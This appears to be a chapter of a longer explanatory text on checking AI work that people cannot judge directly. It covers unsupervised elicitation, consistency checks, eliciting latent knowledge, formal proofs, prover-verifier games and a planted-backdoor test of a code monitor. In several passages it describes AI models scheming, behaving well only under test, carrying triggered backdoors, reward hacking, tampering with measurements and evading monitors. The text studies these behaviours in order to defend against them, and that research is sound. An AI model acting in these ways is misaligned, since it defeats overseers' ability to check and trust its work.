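In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, including a less compute-intensive relative of coherence maximisation, on data less favourable to them. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political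 leaning better than their factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about arithmetic.

Safety work often involves looking for something rare, so the researchers also trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, at least 99 percent of which were harmless. Only one method then correctly ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one more than 75 percent of the time. This easy-to-hard method, which had learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger, did so 87 percent of the time with a large model but 67 percent with a smaller one. Combining the two approaches, or averaging many unsupervised predictors, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

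### Contradictions in superhuman answers

When people can't judge answers individually, they can still find mistakes by checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50 percent chance of winning a tournament but only a 40 percent chance of getting past the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can see that these forecasts are inconsistent, because the team must get past the group stage to win.

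Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general test. The tester finds inputs with a known relation, works out how the true answers must be related, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, by comparing its evaluations of equivalent positions. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in about 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures across all the tests by a factor of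 only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad cases uncovered up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling.

Passing these tests shows very little about whether a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question is useless but perfectly consistent. It gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100 percent, gives the same answer when a question is rephrased, and satisfies Bayes' rule, which connects conditional probabilities. Likewise, a system that puts the chance of scheming at 10 percent and one that puts it at 30 percent can both be consistent, and the checks give no reason to prefer either.

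Training a model to pass the checks may not make it more consistent in general either. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent of cases, but inconsistencies between answers to rephrased questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

### Reading what the model knows

A model may contain information that its work is bad even though its answers don't reveal it. Suppose a system guards a warehouse and has detected that a thief fixed a photograph in front of the camera. The camera's image looks normal, so a person who sees it will say the goods are safe. The information that the goods are gone is somewhere inside the system, and the overseer wants to extract it.

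Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an addition to the model that reads its internal state and answers questions in plain language. People can train the reporter on situations they understand well enough to know the right answers. The main difficulty is that two different reporters would do equally well in that training: one that translates the model's knowledge, and one that predicts what a person would believe after looking at the evidence. Their answers differ only where people are mistaken, and in those cases nobody can supply the right label.

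If people make ordinary mistakes and mislabel 2 percent of 10,000 training questions, an honest translator disagrees with 200 labels, while a perfect simulator of human belief matches them all. Training will therefore favor the simulator unless something else makes the translator easier to learn.

In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result. Their students had never learned to predict small models' errors, whereas future systems will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Knowledge beyond the human level may also be harder to extract, because it won't appear in any human text.

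They did find signs that the student's internal activity encodes the right answers. A simple classifier trained on true answers to read that activity was right 72 percent of the time on a set of language tasks. After the student had trained on weak, partly wrong labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for fully retraining the model on true answers. Training the student on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract, but the classifier still had to be trained on true answers.

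### Estimating failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which Christiano founded, now works mainly on a different route into the model. One of its researchers described the programme in 2026 in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as a personal account. The aim is to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic from its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without waiting for it to happen in a test. The hoped-for procedure is:

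1. Watch the model during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.
2. Turn these records into advice for an estimator, a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

The estimator must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC's example is to estimate whether numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose 1,000 of them are checked, and 485 have an even number and 515 an odd number. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of about 48.5 percent even for the whole range. ARC's kind of estimator starts with a reason to expect a 50–50 split and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so its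 estimate stays very close to 50 percent. Sampling is unsuitable for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the unexamined cases are the ones where its behaviour differs.

ARC conjectures that for every kind of network, some estimator of this sort does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle, and has an estimator that beats sampling for one simple kind of network with random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights. A finished network's workings might even be so obscure that no feasible analysis could recover them, which is why ARC wants to watch the training.

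Most of the programme remains to be done. ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to find and use structure in even one non-trivial example. It has spent little time on realistic inputs, and less on what the model should be aligned to, which would need an exact mathematical definition of good behaviour. The part closest to eliciting latent knowledge is a way to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as in the warehouse. That work is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

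### Combining these methods with better judging

These approaches can be combined. Ansh describes a scheme where a model criticises two answers, a person picks the better one and says how sure they are, and the reward model trains only on the confident choices. Critique assistance improves the labels, and the reward model has to generalise to the cases where the person was unsure. Similarly, people could split up a task with the help of a weak model, as in amplification, and then train a stronger model on the combined answers in the hope that it surpasses them.

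Coherence maximisation also leaves work for people. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow and let the model label which responses follow them. Someone must then make sure the model applies the principles as intended, and the researchers propose assisted judging for this.

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines combining the methods to train an AI alignment researcher. Training would start with human demonstrations, then add human judgments, then AI assistance and weak-to-strong generalisation, with each step taking the researcher further. Leike also makes the bold claim that getting models to use everything they know would go a long way towards solving deception. A monitor that used its full ability could catch an equally able system, provided there is a generator–verifier gap for bad behaviour, meaning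 that it is easier to detect than to produce.

### Testing without the answers

The evidence for all these methods comes from tasks with known answers. Every term in the formula for the performance gap recovered requires those answers, and Burns and colleagues also used them to check their methods many times while improving them. A developer who used the same methods on work that nobody can judge would not know how much of the gap the trained student had recovered.

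No amount of unlabelled data can make up for a lack of true labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are identical, but training on a particular supervisor's labels raises the average squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. The developer can't observe anything that distinguishes the two. Li and Cai also find that a small number of true labels may be enough. For instance, choosing the best mix of five supervisors for a given student requires using the labels to determine at most four unknown quantities.

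For some work, experts could produce those few labels at great expense. The two established sources Leike lists are running the work to see what happens and paying experts who are better than the original judges. Leike expects both to run out as systems improve. Planted flaws can partly replace these sources. Ansh proposes testing the methods in fields that resemble the important ones but have known answers, using the same models that developers plan to deploy.

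That substitute would fail if a scheming model did honest work only in the checkable fields. Ansh sees no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on such a model. One commenter on the post expects that no weak-to-strong method could pass a test in which the strong model deliberately works against it, though some methods for strengthening the judge might.

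## Can tasks be redesigned so that their results can be checked?

If nobody can judge a piece of work, people can sometimes ask for different work that does the same job and is easier to judge. The websites mentioned earlier that refuse raw HTML do this with comments. An HTML comment could contain a script that takes over other readers' accounts, and attackers have many ways of hiding one. Many sites therefore accept only Markdown, in which a user puts asterisks around a word to make it bold, and the site's program converts the comment into HTML. If that program can produce only bold text, lists, ordinary links and a few other harmless elements, no comment can contain a script, so the site no longer has to tell harmful code from harmless code.

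Restricting users to Markdown lets a site be certain that the code in their comments is safe, but it also prevents them from posting things like interactive charts. Employees who need a chart can still write HTML, but the site then relies on code reviews and the threat of dismissal. The restriction also doesn't ensure that what a comment says is true.

In the earlier toy inequality, a redesign lowers *v*, the ability needed to judge the work, and often raises *g*, the ability needed to produce it. Debate and task-splitting lower *v* by changing what the judge looks at. A redesign can also change what the generator has to deliver.

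### Proofs that a computer can check

The strictest requirement is a machine-checked proof. The generator writes out every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so persuasive writing has no effect on the result. Such proofs used to take too much work for most purposes, but the blog Computational Complexity (2026) pointed out that by September 2026 people could leave the Lean code to AI.

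Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a very favourable case. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious flaw, which Wiles took a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of the repaired proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

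Anthropic then rebuilt the proof as a single project, using a build that fails if the theorem depends on anything except Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second, independently written kernel accepted every step. A full build takes about six hours on 96 processor cores. People can accept the proof without reading its 13 million lines, but they still have to agree that one line expresses Fermat's claim and trust the checking software.

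The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Mistakes like this waste effort, but they can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

The checking software also needs care. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a short, bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. Lean had two ways of carrying out the same text operation that gave different results. The company used the difference to prove that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. The proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler, not on a fault in the kernel. Listing the axioms therefore exposed it, and Anthropic's build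 would have rejected it.

### Does the specification say what people meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Most tasks have no such statement, and Wentworth objected earlier that writing one for a contractor's code can take as much work as writing the code. He also expects security experts to distrust the assumptions behind any proof about the code.

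Some specifications are much shorter than the programs they describe. A fast sorting program can be long and complicated, but its specification only requires that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Even a specification this short can go wrong. If it left out the second requirement, a useless program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet it.

People can also specify only the most important requirements, for example that a payment system must never charge a customer twice for one order. Engineers routinely write such limited specifications for robots and medical devices. The payment system might still be slow or confusing, but people can notice those faults by using it.

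A specification can be worth writing even if it takes as much work as the code. It saves no labour the first time, but people can reuse it for later versions. It also makes checking more robust, because a generator cannot get around it by writing code that merely looks good. This works for software whose requirements people can list, but not for choosing a refrigerator or a ten-year strategy, where people can't yet say exactly what they want.

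### When the proof depends on a model of the world

A theorem about numbers needs no description of the physical world, but a proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three things:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
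3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a system that runs a power grid, the proof applies to a model of the grid, so the guarantee is only as good as the model. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for systems that deal with people or the economy, and suggest having AI write those models and experts audit them. A model could assume that people might do anything within a certain range, instead of predicting what they will do, and the system would have to be safe in every case. This is cautious, but a wide range could rule out useful actions by the system along with dangerous ones.

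In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is also very sceptical that such methods will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

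Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, that is 99 percent if *ε* is 0.001 percent, but only 37 percent if *ε* is 0.1 percent. The proof is valid in both cases, so it can't be used to determine *ε*.

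They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against people would have to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could audit such a model. Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but people still have to judge the assumptions.

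The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would build better tools instead, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

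By May 2026, the programme had moved £18 million to these tools and made cybersecurity its first application. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, also considers a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before. The security work has a precedent in seL4, a verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. For scientific models, such as climate models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. As with consistency checks on forecasts, a model could pass and still be wrong.

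### Training models to write work that a weaker judge can check

Most arguments will never have a formal proof, but a generator can learn to write them more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
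2. A much larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions so hard to follow that people's accuracy fell. When models trained with the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and more of them were correct.

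However, the helpful prover solved only about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only on answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth, and solutions were accurate but hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures.

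Training for correctness and checkability separately may avoid most of the loss in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a solver to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a model trained with their version of the original prover-verifier game. They suspect that the original game may also do badly because the model cannot reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

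Both methods train models on problems with known correct answers. For open-ended work, developers would have to hope that the clear writing models learn on these problems carries over, and that it still makes errors easier to see.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning when the answer is right by luck. On a question with four options, a model with faulty reasoning will still be right about a quarter of the time. Rewarding each step identifies where the reasoning went wrong. Reddy and Karmakar cite earlier experiments in which this worked better on hard mathematics problems than rewarding answers alone.

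Step rewards are expensive if people have to label every step. If a reward model replaces them, the generator can learn to exploit it, so Reddy and Karmakar rate this kind of feedback as only partly robust. In the Google DeepMind experiments on debate, requiring short numbered steps also lowered the generator's peak accuracy. Step rewards also require steps that someone can judge separately, which a mathematical derivation usually has but a judgment about a company's prospects may not.

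### Letting events settle the question

Sometimes a measurement can replace an opinion. For example, a judge can time a program instead of guessing whether it is fast. If the result isn't known yet, the generator can predict it and be rewarded once it is. With a suitable scoring rule, the generator does best by stating the probability it believes. The penalty could be the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A generator that believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent, 0.25 for saying 50 percent, and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

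Reddy and Karmakar want to build AI training on this idea. A model would express its reasoning as claims with probabilities. A second model would predict how each claim will turn out, which would give an immediate reward. Real outcomes would later correct these predictions.

They tested one part of this, the correction of a judge by real outcomes. In each round of a simulation with short programs, they ran the 32 programs that a judge rated highest and retrained the judge on the results. Over ten rounds, the true score of the judge's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. When the judge was not retrained, that score fell to 0.125.

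They also trained a small language model on real programming problems, with four sources of reward. The true score comes from running the programs' tests.

| Source of the reward | Best true score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that never changes | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Judge updated with another model's opinions | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Judge updated by testing 10% of the programs | 0.665 | 0.397 |
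| Tests of every program | 0.687 | 0.460 |

Testing a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage, and real test results worked better than a model's opinions. But these are single runs. Even the model trained on every test result ended well below its best score, so the judges' errors can't explain all of the decline.

Several other predictions failed. The researchers had hoped that the judge's measured errors would warn developers of reward hacking, but these errors barely correlated with how far the judge's scores exceeded the true ones (0.06; the test required at least 0.5). In the simulations, testing the programs the judge preferred was about ten times as efficient as testing random ones, but this advantage disappeared on real code. Showing a language-model judge its past errors made it less accurate.

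The rest is a proposal. Nobody has shown that a model can express open-ended reasoning as claims that can be checked against what happens, or built the second model for such a wide range of claims. In all the experiments, "reality" was a program that runs in seconds. For slower questions, Reddy and Karmakar suggest training on texts from before a certain date and scoring claims against what happened afterwards, which works only where someone recorded the outcome. They also warn that a model might stick to claims that are easy to check, tamper with the measurements, or make its predictions come true. For example, a purchasing system that predicts a supplier's bankruptcy could earn its reward by cancelling its orders from that supplier.

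### Turning "is this safety method good?" into a test

Suppose a laboratory has a monitor that reads a coding agent's programs and flags hidden backdoors. Experts could argue about whether it is good, or the laboratory could run a test:

1. The laboratory defines "good" as missing fewer than 10 percent of backdoors and flagging at most 2 percent of clean programs.
2. A separate team plants one known backdoor in each of 200 real programs. It makes harmless edits to 1,000 others, so that the monitor can't succeed just by noticing edits.
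3. Before anyone sees a result, the laboratory registers the rule for passing: at most 12 missed backdoors and 20 false alarms.
4. The monitor runs once, and someone compares its flags with the list of planted backdoors.

A monitor that missed 10 percent of such backdoors would miss 12 or fewer only about 3 percent of the time, so passing is good evidence that a monitor's miss rate on backdoors like these is below 10 percent. Scoring the test requires only counting the misses. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could help supply planted flaws for training critics, and it could also help supply them for tests.

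The test leaves out a great deal:

- Real backdoors may differ from planted ones. If the monitor catches 94 percent of the familiar kind but 10 percent of a new kind, and a fifth of real backdoors are new, it catches only 77 percent overall.
- Some of the "clean" programs may contain backdoors that nobody knows about. The monitor would lose marks for finding them.
- An agent that trains against the monitor may learn to evade it. Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of attacking their verifiers and consider this far from a complete test.
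- The agent may behave well only when it recognises a test, or have a backdoor of its own that testers can't feasibly find without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.
- The registered rule may be a bad one. Reddy and Karmakar found that two of their own rules were badly designed, and that their method had passed one of them for the wrong reason.
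- The test doesn't show whether catching 90 percent of backdoors makes the agent safe enough to use.

People still have to judge whether the planted backdoors resemble the real ones and whether the thresholds are strict enough. These questions are narrower than whether the monitor is good, but there is no known correct answer for checking the judgment about thresholds.

### What does checkability cost?

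| Method | Cost in performance | Scope | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted format | Loses whatever the format excludes | Tasks where a safe subset is still useful | Almost none |
| Machine-checked proof | Much longer work, and designs that are simple enough to prove | Mathematics, software, and systems with a trusted world model | Days for a very large proof, plus the time to write a specification |
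| Legibility training | About 20 points in 2024, almost none in a small test with a translator | Demonstrated only on problems with known answers | Extra training, then little |
| Step rewards | Sometimes a less natural way of working | Work with steps that someone can judge | Time to label the steps |
| Measurements and predictions | Effort goes to whatever is measured | Outcomes that someone can observe | Seconds for a program, years for a strategy |

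Whether it is worth the effort to prove that a program meets its specification depends on what causes the system's failures. Suppose a payment system would have 100 serious failures, 90 from programming errors and 10 from a wrong specification. A proof would prevent 90 of them. Now suppose a grid controller would also have 100, but 10 from programming errors and 90 from a wrong model of the grid. A proof would prevent only 10, and people may trust it enough to connect a system they would otherwise have kept offline.

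Optimisation can also move failures into the part that isn't checked. A generator that can't pass the check with faulty code may still pass by exploiting an omission in the specification. The danger is greatest when the generator also writes the specification, builds the world model or chooses which predictions to make. As AI-written proofs become routine, trust, in Ammann's words, "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people should use the time they save to check those.

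Much of a ten-year strategy is likely to remain unchecked. A company entering a new country could attach fifty forecasts about delivery costs and early sales to its strategy, all of which can be checked within a year. All fifty could be correct and the strategy could still fail in year six because a competitor responds in a way that none of them covered.
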